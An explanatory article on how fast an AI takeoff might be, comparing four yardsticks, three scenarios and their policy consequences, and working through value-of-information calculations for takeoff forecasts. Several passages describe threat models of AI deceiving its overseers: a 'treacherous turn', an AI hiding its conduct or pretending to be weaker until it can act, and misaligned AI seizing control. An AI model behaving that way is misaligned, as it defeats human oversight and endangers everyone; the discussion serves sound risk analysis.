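# What forecasts of AI takeoff are worth: how knowing the likely scenario changes what people should do

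## What AI takeoff means and why its speed is disputed

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable, together with its effects on the world. Nobody has observed one. People who study the question disagree about whether a takeoff would last days, years or decades, and some doubt that one will happen at all. A takeoff's speed would affect how much warning governments get and how far one company or country could pull ahead of the rest.

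A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and the world changes little before it begins. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and weaker AI changes the world before it ends. Many writers use the words differently. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that people often say "slow" when they mean smooth, with no sudden jump. A smooth takeoff might finish at an earlier date than a jumpy one, because AI would help build better AI throughout. Raemon also reports that listeners take "slow takeoff" to mean that advanced AI is far off, which is a separate matter.

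### Takeoff and timelines

Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive, while takeoff is about how fast things change afterwards. Two people can agree on the timeline and disagree about takeoff. For example, both might expect human-level AI in 2030, but one expects the world to be unrecognisable by 2031 and the other expects 2060 to look like a somewhat richer version of today.

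Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks much of the present disagreement about AI has this form. Writing in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do, was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even people who worry little about catastrophe often expect it within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them also expect a very long wait between AGI and AI transforming the physical world. Part of that wait may come from how they define AGI. She thinks the people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a weaker kind in mind, which would arrive earlier and leave more progress to be made before the transformation.

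Timelines and takeoff speed are separate quantities, but evidence about one still bears on the other, and a faster takeoff can go with either a later or an earlier AGI. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* points out that, for a given amount of computation needed to train AGI, a faster takeoff implies a later AGI, because weaker systems do less along the way to speed up research. In his 2023 summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson also describes an opposite effect. If AGI is easy to build, it comes sooner and the gap between weaker AI and AGI is smaller, so takeoff is also faster. Someone who learns only that AGI will come early should therefore lean towards a faster takeoff, unless AGI is early because weaker AI is already doing much of the research.

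### Four yardsticks

The classic measure of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sets out his three categories. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The measure tracks AI's abilities and leaves out changes in the economy. Cotra finds both "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" slippery, and thinks it is hard to say how far beyond people a system must be to count as superintelligent without naming something it can do in the world.

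Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the period before human-level AI. His main measure is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so a task that accounts for 2% of the world's pay counts for 2%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from reorganizing their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of all the people now doing those tasks. Neither condition requires anyone to have deployed the AI, so the world could pass the 20% mark with little visible change in offices.

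Davidson admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, and by 50% AI may already have transformed the economy. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. The measure suits economic models but is hard to observe, since no statistical office counts the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do.

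In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output, which statistical offices measure. Takeoff is slow by this test if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At current growth, doubling takes roughly two decades. The *Takeoff speeds report* converts the test into ratios between successive doubling times. If the economy takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four before them, going back to 1100, had ratios between 2 and 3.

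Output has a serious drawback as a measure of AI because it can lag far behind what the systems can do. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). On that path, the four-year doubling would never happen, and people could not use growth figures to see the catastrophe coming.

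Cotra measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. She defines one "year of progress" as the average yearly pace of fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft over roughly the last twenty years. She then supposes that AI takes over all the intellectual work of those fields in 2028, and considers how many such years of progress each calendar year would bring. This measure is closer than Bostrom's to what people outside AI companies would notice. But the result depends on how hard the new technologies are to build, which few people have worked out. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) illustrates this by comparing an axe with a nuclear weapon, which is probably much harder to invent no matter who does it. An average over many fields could also hide much faster progress in one dangerous field.

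Two of these measures track what AI can do, and two track its effects on the world. Davidson calls the speeds of these changes capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and shows that either can be faster than the other. Regulation might keep very capable AI out of the economy and then loosen over decades, so that impact lagged behind capabilities. Or regulation might prevent any economic effect until a misaligned AGI, one with aims its makers did not intend, seized control all at once. The impact would then be more sudden than the growth in ability behind it.

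A hypothetical future shows how far verdicts on takeoff speed can diverge. AI becomes able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them at the start of 2036. Superintelligence follows six months later, but shortages of chips, robots and building permits keep most of the economy from advancing as quickly. World output doubles between 2034 and 2038, and first doubles within a single year in 2041. Physical technology advances at three times its old pace in 2037 and ten times in 2041.

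| Yardstick | Reading in the invented future | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | 6 months | Fast by the days-to-months standard; "moderate" in Bostrom's categories |
| AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | 6 years | Slow |
| Order of the doublings of world output | Four-year doubling ends in 2038, first one-year doubling in 2041 | Slow |
| Years of physical progress per calendar year | 3 in 2037, 10 in 2041 | Slow |

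Davidson's own best guesses in 2023 were similar. His median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% was three years, with a wide spread, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. A reader who saw only the second estimate would think he expected a fast takeoff.

### Three views of what happens

Believers in an explosive takeoff expect software alone to drive it. Today only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. As GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) explains, companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating this research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then build better successors. The result would be an intelligence explosion, rapid and self-reinforcing progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The phrase goes back to the computer scientist I.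 J. Good, whom CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes from 1964. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes the feedback loop with computing power held constant. Better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software and therefore better AI. Proponents think this could happen so quickly because it requires no new factories. In Cotra's sketch of this view, physical technology barely changes during the explosion, but afterwards the new systems produce, within months or even days, inventions that would have taken people centuries.

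A second group also expects AI to improve AI, but thinks the loop has to pass through the physical economy. Better AI needs chips, the machines that make chips, data centres and power as well as software, and on this view the feedback becomes strong only when AI and robots can also do the physical work involved in all of these. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, each with its own time lag. On this second view, acceleration takes years, and people see factories and supply chains changing before AI can do the whole of a scientist's job. Even so, Cotra's version of slow takeoff goes from automated science to a world out of science fiction in a matter of years. In Davidson's simulations, with his best-guess inputs, human investment alone takes about 12 years to carry AI from the 20% mark to 100%. Letting partly automated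 research and a growing economy feed back into the process cuts that to about 5 years.

The third view is that no takeoff will come. AI may automate much scientific work, but this may speed up research only modestly, or only keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have stalled. AGI would be the next in a line of inventions that sustain growth of about 2% a year in the richest economies, perhaps adding half a percentage point. On this view, research depends on much besides the number of clever researchers, and each new idea tends to take more effort than the last. This outline comes from Cotra, who does not hold the view, and sceptics might well put their case more strongly.

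### Where the views part

One dispute concerns the software loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing effects. AI researchers that improve AI software become better at improving it further, but returns diminish as they use up the easy improvements. A simple model captures the balance in one number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the supply of AI labour grows in step with quality, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last when *r* is above 1. The doublings come at a steady pace when *r* is exactly 1 and get further and further apart when it is below 1. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if every round of improvement takes a fixed time, rather than getting shorter, progress cannot become unlimited by any finite date,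 however large the gain from each round.

Current evidence does not settle the value of *r*. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The rise is steep, but the company is reporting on itself, and the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how fast returns to that work diminish. According to CSET, some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in AI researchers' use of AI, while others see something more mundane. The GovAI paper, co-written by Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, among others, argues that the loop could overcome the frictions. It also concedes, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), that hardware limits, tasks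 that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

Even if the software loop worked completely, what happens outside the data centre would remain uncertain. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly. Whether a huge population of such AIs could then produce advanced nanotechnology within a couple of years is a separate question, and Epoch AI can name only one public attempt at the kind of estimate it wants, for energy production. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes an older objection, that scientific and engineering projects do not run in days or hours. This counts against the shortest of Bostrom's categories, though less against a takeoff of several months, and it is based on projects carried out at human speed.

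Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether weaker AI will transform the world before incredibly powerful AI exists. Christiano argues that someone will first have a slightly worse version, with nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse version will come first but rejects the claim about its effect. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. He also argues that an AI that could hide 95% of its conduct from its operators would wait to act until it could hide all of it. Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected for usefulness, whereas AI developers do, so usefulness should climb more smoothly in AI. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still found a small design change that opened up a vast range of abilities at once, and that AI developers may stumble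 on one too. Since then, AI has played a growing part in AI research, which is an intermediate effect of the kind Christiano expected. But this effect has appeared inside the companies that build AI, and his test is about the whole economy.

### From scenarios to decisions

People have to act while these arguments go on, and decision theory offers a small vocabulary for doing so. A scenario is one way the future might go, such as fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff. An action is something that a person or organisation could do. The payoff is how good the result is when a particular action meets a particular scenario, on whatever scale the decision-maker uses to compare results. The prior is the probability that the decision-maker gives a scenario before new evidence arrives. The expected value of an action is the average of its payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the probability of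 its scenario:

expected value = P(fast) × payoff if fast + P(slow) × payoff if slow + P(none) × payoff if none

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation can fund either emergency planning or a research institute that needs ten years to mature. Planning is worth 10 under fast takeoff, 4 under slow takeoff and 1 under none, while the institute is worth 2, 9 and 3. If the initial probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%, planning has an expected value of 3 + 2 + 0.2 = 5.2 and the institute 0.6 + 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.7, so the foundation should fund the institute. If persuasive research then moves the probabilities to 50%, 35% and 15%, planning rises to 6.55 and the institute falls to 4.6, so the foundation should fund planning instead. If the research had raised the probability of fast takeoff only to 31%, with the other two shrinking in proportion, the foundation would still have funded the institute.

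Forecasting also uses money and skilled people that could have gone to the planning or the institute. So what is it worth to know which scenario is coming?

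## What people would do differently under fast, slow and no takeoff

A better estimate of takeoff speed is useful only if it could change what people do, as it did for the foundation choosing between emergency planning and a research institute. Takeoff speed can affect who works on safety, whether visible failures come before fatal ones, and whether today's work still applies later. It can also affect how much a short lead is worth and how long governments have to respond.

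### Who does the safety work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If takeoff is fast, the danger that AI will seize control may never become much more obvious than it is now. The people who already worry about it would then have to solve most of the technical problems themselves. If takeoff is slow, many of those problems will appear first in weaker systems that cannot cause a catastrophe, and companies will pay engineers to fix them. A researcher who expects this should look for the problems companies will leave unsolved.

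One way to oversee an AI is to have another AI help people check its answers. Companies will probably use a simple version of this method anyway, since they will be used to asking AI for help with everything else. Someone who expects a fast takeoff has reason to develop the method fully now, while someone who expects a slow one may do more good by working out where the simple version will fail and whether companies will notice. Working that out requires guessing how people in industry will behave, as well as technical judgement.

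Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, suggested that in a slow takeoff public support for AI safety might match or exceed support for work on climate change. People might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord are guessing at this figure and offer no calculation for it. Each researcher could also achieve several times more, because the threat would be much clearer by then. Some research has to be done in sequence, but they expect the quantity of later work to matter more. They infer that early technical work should mostly aim at fast takeoff.

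More work would not help if it went to the wrong problems. Companies have reason to fix the faults that customers can see. If they stop training once complaints stop, hidden faults may remain, and the danger would look no more obvious after years of slow takeoff than before. Social media offers mixed evidence. Users notice clickbait in a news feed but don't complain about a slant they cannot see. But outsiders noticed that feeds could surround people with opinions they already held, and they put pressure on the companies. Fixes may also apply to only one product. A carmaker that corrects a thousand separate errors in a self-driving car may learn little that helps anyone control a system with much broader abilities.

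Extra people cannot make up for all of the lost time, either. Researchers in a new field have to write textbooks, train students and persuade doubters. Plate tectonics, for example, took decades to be generally accepted. Early research therefore keeps some of its value in a slow takeoff, however many people join later.

Calendar time may also be a poor guide to how much work a takeoff allows. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work happens during it. If AI tools made every safety researcher 100 times as productive, a three-month takeoff would allow as much work as 25 years at the old pace. But researchers would need to trust those tools, and some experiments would still take months to run.

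### Whether a warning comes first

A warning shot is a visible, survivable AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger. Slow takeoff gives more opportunity for one, because for years AI would be able to do real but not irreversible damage. Issawiki's *Importance of knowing about AI takeoff* contrasts warning shots with a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. People who expect a treacherous turn need a much fuller theory of alignment before they build powerful systems, while those who expect warnings can rely more on trial and error.

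Developers already work by trial and error, and in a slow takeoff they could continue to do so. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a language model's restrictions. When someone finds one, the company can patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, researchers would have to prepare all the necessary theory in advance, with no chance to experiment.

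Slow growth in an AI's abilities does not guarantee warnings. Yudkowsky's point about deception applies here too, and Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year, and observers would see nothing unusual until it acted.

People may also see AI failures and not respond to them. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who remarked after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a sign of disaster to one person and, because nothing terrible happened, like a small bug to another. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics caused by AI, several military uses and cyberattacks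 on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no such event will bring an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI with COVID-19, which most people think the world handled badly, though they disagree about what went wrong.

Some past disasters led to international agreements. The Option Space, a newsletter, lists conditions that helped, including clear evidence of the cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with compatible interests, a competent body to draft the treaty, and a remedy that countries could adopt quickly. It says AI incidents probably won't meet these conditions easily, and recommends building institutions before a crisis. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can therefore usefully draft treaty texts and technical standards now, so that they are ready when an incident makes governments willing to act.

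*Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that governments may act on AI without a disaster. It says politicians could wait for a disaster like Chernobyl because it did not clearly threaten their own lives, whereas an AI catastrophe would. Governments also understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one. The post adds that milder events can draw attention, such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A commenter replies that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, so they need something vivid to change their minds, though a realistic fictional scenario might be enough.

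Fast and slow takeoff differ in whether governments get a warning. This difference matters most for undecided governments that have a workable plan but are under too little pressure to adopt it. It matters less for governments that would act without a warning or would fail to act even with one.

### Whether today's work still fits

If a fast takeoff began soon, work on current models, companies and laws would still be relevant. In a slow takeoff, years of upheaval would come before the most dangerous systems. Organisations might close, methods that nobody has thought of yet might replace current ones, and mass unemployment might bring down the governments that passed the first AI laws. A slow takeoff therefore favours general understanding, and people who can adapt it, over detailed plans for particular institutions.

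*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends broadly similar investments: technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. These should keep their value even if AI develops along a different technical path. Language models drafted the report for the research organisation RAND, and staff checked and revised it. It sorts policies mainly by when AGI arrives, so applying its advice to takeoff speed requires some inference. A fast takeoff in 2050 could happen in a world as unfamiliar as one where a slow takeoff began in 2030.

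Work specific to today's models may stay useful for longer than this suggests. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* predicts that developers will use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. Methods for today's models would then contribute to methods for later ones, even after today's models were obsolete. This depends on ability not jumping too far between generations, but it could work even if takeoff were fairly fast. For this kind of research, a forecast of how smooth progress will be may be more useful than one of how long it will take.

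Some dangers would arise only during a period that a fast takeoff would skip. Issawiki mentions propaganda produced by AI. Someone who expects several years of increasingly persuasive AI has good reason to prepare for it now, but there is less reason to do so if they expect superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI, because propaganda would have little time to change an election.

### What a short lead is worth

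A lead matters more when technology advances faster, as Cotra's measure of physical progress shows. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If each calendar year brings three years of progress, the leader is ahead by a year and a half of work at the old pace. If each calendar year brings 200 years of progress, the same six months is a lead of a century. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, it would probably give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on everyone else.

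*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a similar claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of only months could mean having substantially superhuman AI while rivals have roughly human-level AI. He expects this to give the leader a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents.

If takeoff is fast, it matters a great deal who builds the first system to take off and what rules they follow. Protecting AI models from theft becomes urgent, and persuading a few executives or officials may achieve more than years of public campaigning. Astral Codex Ten points out that the first developer would control the whole process and could make good choices without the usual lobbying. A slow takeoff would offer many more opportunities to influence events, but nobody would be in charge, so people should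 build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff to spread power more widely. Developers would probably license copies of their AI for many uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. That would preserve more of the existing balance of power and make the world less vulnerable to the failure of any single system. They think it is unclear whether this is better overall, because some of the many powerful systems may be misaligned, and the safe ones would have to be capable enough to compete with them.

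Without a takeoff, a country that is six months ahead in AI has roughly six months before others can match what it does now. Even a much longer lead may matter little if other countries make better use of the technology. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their economies, not necessarily those that invented it. A government that accepts this should spend more on helping ordinary firms adopt AI and less on trying to be first.

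The need for physical experiments is the main reason to doubt that a short lead would bring dominance. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models how much superintelligence would speed up the search for new technology. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon finds something productive, so superintelligence speeds up the work only 1.8 times. It gives a large advantage only when there are many possible ideas and test results are noisy, but in those conditions the AI also has to run many experiments, which take time. This is a serious objection to forecasts of sudden leads in weapons and manufacturing. It applies less to an AI that gains power by breaking into computers or persuading people, since it could do both with existing technology.

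### How long institutions have to respond

Governments are slow even when they agree on what to do. Suppose a country needs two years to pass an AI law and three more to staff the agency that enforces it. If takeoff lasts three months, only laws and agencies that already exist can help. If it lasts eight years, legislators could start when takeoff starts and still have three years of enforcement before it ends. Fast takeoff therefore favours passing laws early, including emergency powers that officials can use at once, while slow takeoff favours rules that legislators can revise as they learn.

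International agreements take longer still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that rules restraining AI development would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they could give an advantage to countries that ignored them. It also suggests that a power with a large lead could be cautious during the fastest changes, perhaps after promising to share the benefits with its rivals. Such promises are hard to make believable, and negotiators would have little time to work out how during a fast takeoff.

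If there is no takeoff, governments can mostly respond in the ordinary way. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, consider it normal for a technology to be used unsafely at first, before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. Without a takeoff, passing detailed laws before the harms are clear could do more damage than waiting. Sarma and colleagues mention that such laws could impose compliance costs that favour large companies, create barriers to openly shared models, and deter people from attempting some innovations.

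Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for signs such as job losses and falling wages before activating help for workers. But governments have to prepare that help before they know whether they will need it, because retraining programmes, better unemployment insurance and benefits that follow people between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. If AI automated a broad range of office work very quickly, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

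A long takeoff might still leave governments unprepared. People get used to each small advance, and every year without a disaster makes earlier warnings look exaggerated. Firms and public services come to depend on AI and resist cutting back. Regulation could also hide signs of progress by keeping useful products off the market. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky has suggested, apparently in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

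A slow takeoff may also be too fast for politics. A four-year takeoff could begin and end within one five-year parliamentary term. Governments may have less than four years to respond, because outsiders might see little of AI's progress inside companies, according to Sarma and colleagues. They warn that under the shortest timelines, officials may have to make their most important decisions before they have the evidence.

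People disagree about how much a few years would help. One commenter on *The Problem*, a LessWrong post about the danger of extinction from AI, says that its strong conclusions depend on a very fast takeoff. The commenter suggests that people might have three years to work on nearly human-level systems before the most dangerous ones exist. Three years could help researchers who can run new experiments every week much more than it would help diplomats who are starting a treaty from nothing.

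### Which choices change

The table applies these arguments to particular choices. Most entries are inferences, since nobody has tested any of these policies in a takeoff. Field building means recruiting and training people to work on AI safety and governance.

| Choice | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | No takeoff | Does the best choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of alignment research | Methods that must work without trial and error on much stronger systems | Problems that companies will neglect; ways to use each generation of AI to check the next | Reliability of current products and protection against misuse | Yes |
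| Legislation | Pass emergency powers and reporting duties before takeoff | Pass rules in stages and revise them | Regulate particular harms as they become clear | Yes |
| International agreements | Seek a narrow agreement among the few leading countries now | Prepare treaties and institutions for use after an incident | Negotiate common standards at the usual pace | Yes |
| Field building | Recruit experienced people who can help immediately | Train students and build institutions that take a decade to mature | Train regulators and engineers for each industry | Yes |
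| Labour policy | Prepare payments that governments can start at once | Build insurance and retraining early, then expand them as jobs disappear | Help workers in the industries that lose jobs | Yes |
| Personal preparation | Little that benefits the individual; give to others or enjoy the present | Savings and adaptable skills | Ordinary career and pension planning | Yes |
| Government expertise in evaluating AI | Build it | Build it | Build it | No |
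| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Require them | Require them | Require them | No |
| Autonomous AI control of nuclear weapons and other critical systems | Forbid it for current AI | Forbid it for current AI | Forbid it for current AI | No |
| Secret, rapid improvement of AI inside companies | Watch for it | Watch for it | Watch for it | No |

The advice on personal preparation comes largely from Issawiki, which describes selfish actions as unlikely to benefit an individual in a sudden, extreme takeoff. Savings would be useless after a catastrophe, and perhaps unnecessary if superintelligence made everyone rich. In a more gradual takeoff, a person might live for years in an economy where wages fell and the owners of capital did well, so preparation would matter more. Following the advice for fast takeoff on a weak forecast is risky, because someone who spends their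 pension and then sees no takeoff would find it hard to recover the money.

People who disagree profoundly about takeoff support some of the choices that stay the same across takeoff scenarios. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. They agree that governments should build the expertise to follow AI development, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced systems, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect practical obstacles to prevent an intelligence explosion.

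A takeoff forecast cannot improve a choice that is already the best one in every scenario. This condition is stricter than robustness, because a robust action only has to do acceptably well in every plausible scenario, and a forecast might still help someone find a better one. For example, government expertise may be worth having whatever happens, but a minister who knew that takeoff would begin next month might move the money to emergency planning. The "No" entries in the table therefore apply to whether to do these things, not how much to spend on them.

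A funder who sides with Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably give alignment research a smaller share of the same budget than one who sides with the *AI 2027* group. In the Asterisk statement, both groups want more alignment research, and both want other safeguards in case it fails. The *AI 2027* group thinks those safeguards will stop working as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the safeguards to help manage the effects of AI.

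## How to calculate what a forecast is worth

A forecast is worth the average amount by which it improves the results of someone's decision. This amount, called the value of information, is the expected payoff of waiting for the forecast before choosing, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it.

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard gave the example of a construction company bidding for a government contract. The lowest bid wins, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. If the company knew that bid, it could bid just below it when the job would still be profitable, and otherwise stay out. Leaving law and morals aside, the most the company should pay the spy is its expected profit with the information minus its expected profit from the best bid it could make without the information.

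### The formulas

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the general calculation for business decisions, such as whether to accept a delivery of parts when some may be defective. Let *s* stand for a scenario and P(*s*) for its prior probability. Let *a* stand for an action and u(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of that action in that scenario. Someone who has to choose now should take the action with the highest expected payoff:

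payoff without a forecast = max over *a* of [ sum over *s* of P(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*) ]

"Max over *a*" means the highest value that any available action gives. If the same person could first learn for certain which scenario was true, they would pick the best action for that scenario. They don't know in advance which one they will hear about, so they average over the scenarios using the prior:

payoff with certainty = sum over *s* of P(*s*) × [ max over *a* of u(*a*, *s*) ]

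The value of perfect information is the payoff with certainty minus the payoff without a forecast.

Real forecasters make mistakes. Let *z* stand for what a forecaster reports, and P(*z* | *s*) for the probability of that report if scenario *s* is true. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of each scenario after the report:

P(*s* | *z*) = P(*z* | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(*z*)

P(*z*) is the overall probability of hearing the report, which is the sum over *s* of P(*z* | *s*) × P(*s*). The person chooses the best action for the revised probabilities. To value the forecast before hearing it, they average over all the reports the forecaster might make:

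payoff with a forecast = sum over *z* of P(*z*) × [ max over *a* of ( sum over *s* of P(*s* | *z*) × u(*a*, *s*) ) ]

The value of a forecast is the payoff with it minus the payoff without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer then subtract the cost of the research to find its expected net gain, which requires measuring cost and payoff on the same scale. In their example, the director of a clinic can measure both in patients cured, because testing a new drug also affects how many people recover during the trial. Someone paying for takeoff research could similarly ask how much safety the money would buy if they spent it directly.

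### Two strategies

A commenter on an online forum about AI risk gave a simple example, using illustrative figures that do not come from data. In this example, slow takeoff has a probability of 80% and fast takeoff 20%. Strategy A has a 50% chance of working in slow takeoff and no chance in fast takeoff. Strategy B has a 5% chance in either. The payoff is the chance that people survive.

Without a forecast, the two strategies offer:

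A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%

B: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% = 5%

The commenter therefore chooses A, even though it is useless in fast takeoff. Suppose the commenter could first find out which takeoff was coming. They would use A if it was slow and B if it was fast:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

Knowing for certain whether takeoff will be slow or fast is worth an average of one percentage point to the commenter. If they learn it will be slow, they gain nothing, because they would have chosen A anyway. If they learn it will be fast, which has a one in five chance, they gain five points by switching to B.

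In a world of eight billion people, a one-point increase in the chance of survival still amounts to 80 million lives in expectation. But the commenter could gain as much by raising strategy A's chance of success in slow takeoff from 50% to 51.25%. If each additional $10 million spent on A raised the overall chance of survival by 0.1 points (again an invented figure), a perfect forecast would be worth at most $100 million.

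Now suppose that the forecaster is right 80% of the time, whichever takeoff is coming. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, 80 have a slow takeoff and 20 a fast one. The forecaster correctly predicts fast takeoff in 16 of the 20 fast worlds, but also wrongly predicts it in 16 of the 80 slow worlds. Half of the predictions of fast takeoff are therefore false alarms. After hearing one, the commenter should lower the probability of slow takeoff from 80% to 50%. A would then have a 25% chance of working, which is still five times as good as B. After a prediction of slow takeoff, A looks even better than before, with a 47% chance. The commenter chooses A in both cases, so the forecast is worth nothing:

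0.32 × 25% + 0.68 × 47% = 40%

A decision threshold is the probability at which two actions are equally good. Here A and B are equally good when the probability of slow takeoff is 10%, because 10% of 50% is 5%. A forecast can only help the commenter if it might lower that probability from 80% to below 10%.

We can calculate how accurate the forecaster would have to be by converting the probabilities to odds. An 80% probability of slow takeoff means odds of 4 to 1, and a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. To lower the probability from 80% to 10%, a prediction of fast takeoff has to divide the odds by 36. If the forecaster is right with probability *q* in each scenario, the prediction divides the odds by *q* / (1 − *q*), which equals 36 when *q* is 36/37, or about 97.3%.

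Above that level, the value of the forecast rises in a straight line, from 0.26 points at 98% accuracy to 0.63 points at 99% and the full point at 100%. The commenter would gain nothing if researchers improved their accuracy below that level, even from 60% to 95%.

### How the prior changes the value

Someone with different beliefs about takeoff would put a different value on the same forecast. The table uses the commenter's two strategies and changes only the prior. Values are in percentage points of survival probability, and each forecast is equally accurate in both scenarios.

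| Prior probability of slow takeoff | Best strategy without a forecast | Chance of survival with it | Value of certainty | Value of a forecast that is 80% accurate | Accuracy needed to change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | B | 5% | 0.45 | 0 | More than 91.7% |
| 5% | B | 5% | 2.25 | 0.85 | More than 67.9% |
| 10% | A or B | 5% | 4.5 | 2.7 | More than 50% |
| 30% | A | 15% | 3.5 | 0.1 | More than 79.4% |
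| 50% | A | 25% | 2.5 | 0 | More than 90% |
| 80% | A | 40% | 1 | 0 | More than 97.3% |

Certainty is worth the most, 4.5 points, to someone whose prior is exactly at the threshold. That person has no reason to prefer either strategy, so any forecaster who does better than chance can help. The 80% accurate forecast that was worthless to the commenter is worth 2.7 points to this person.

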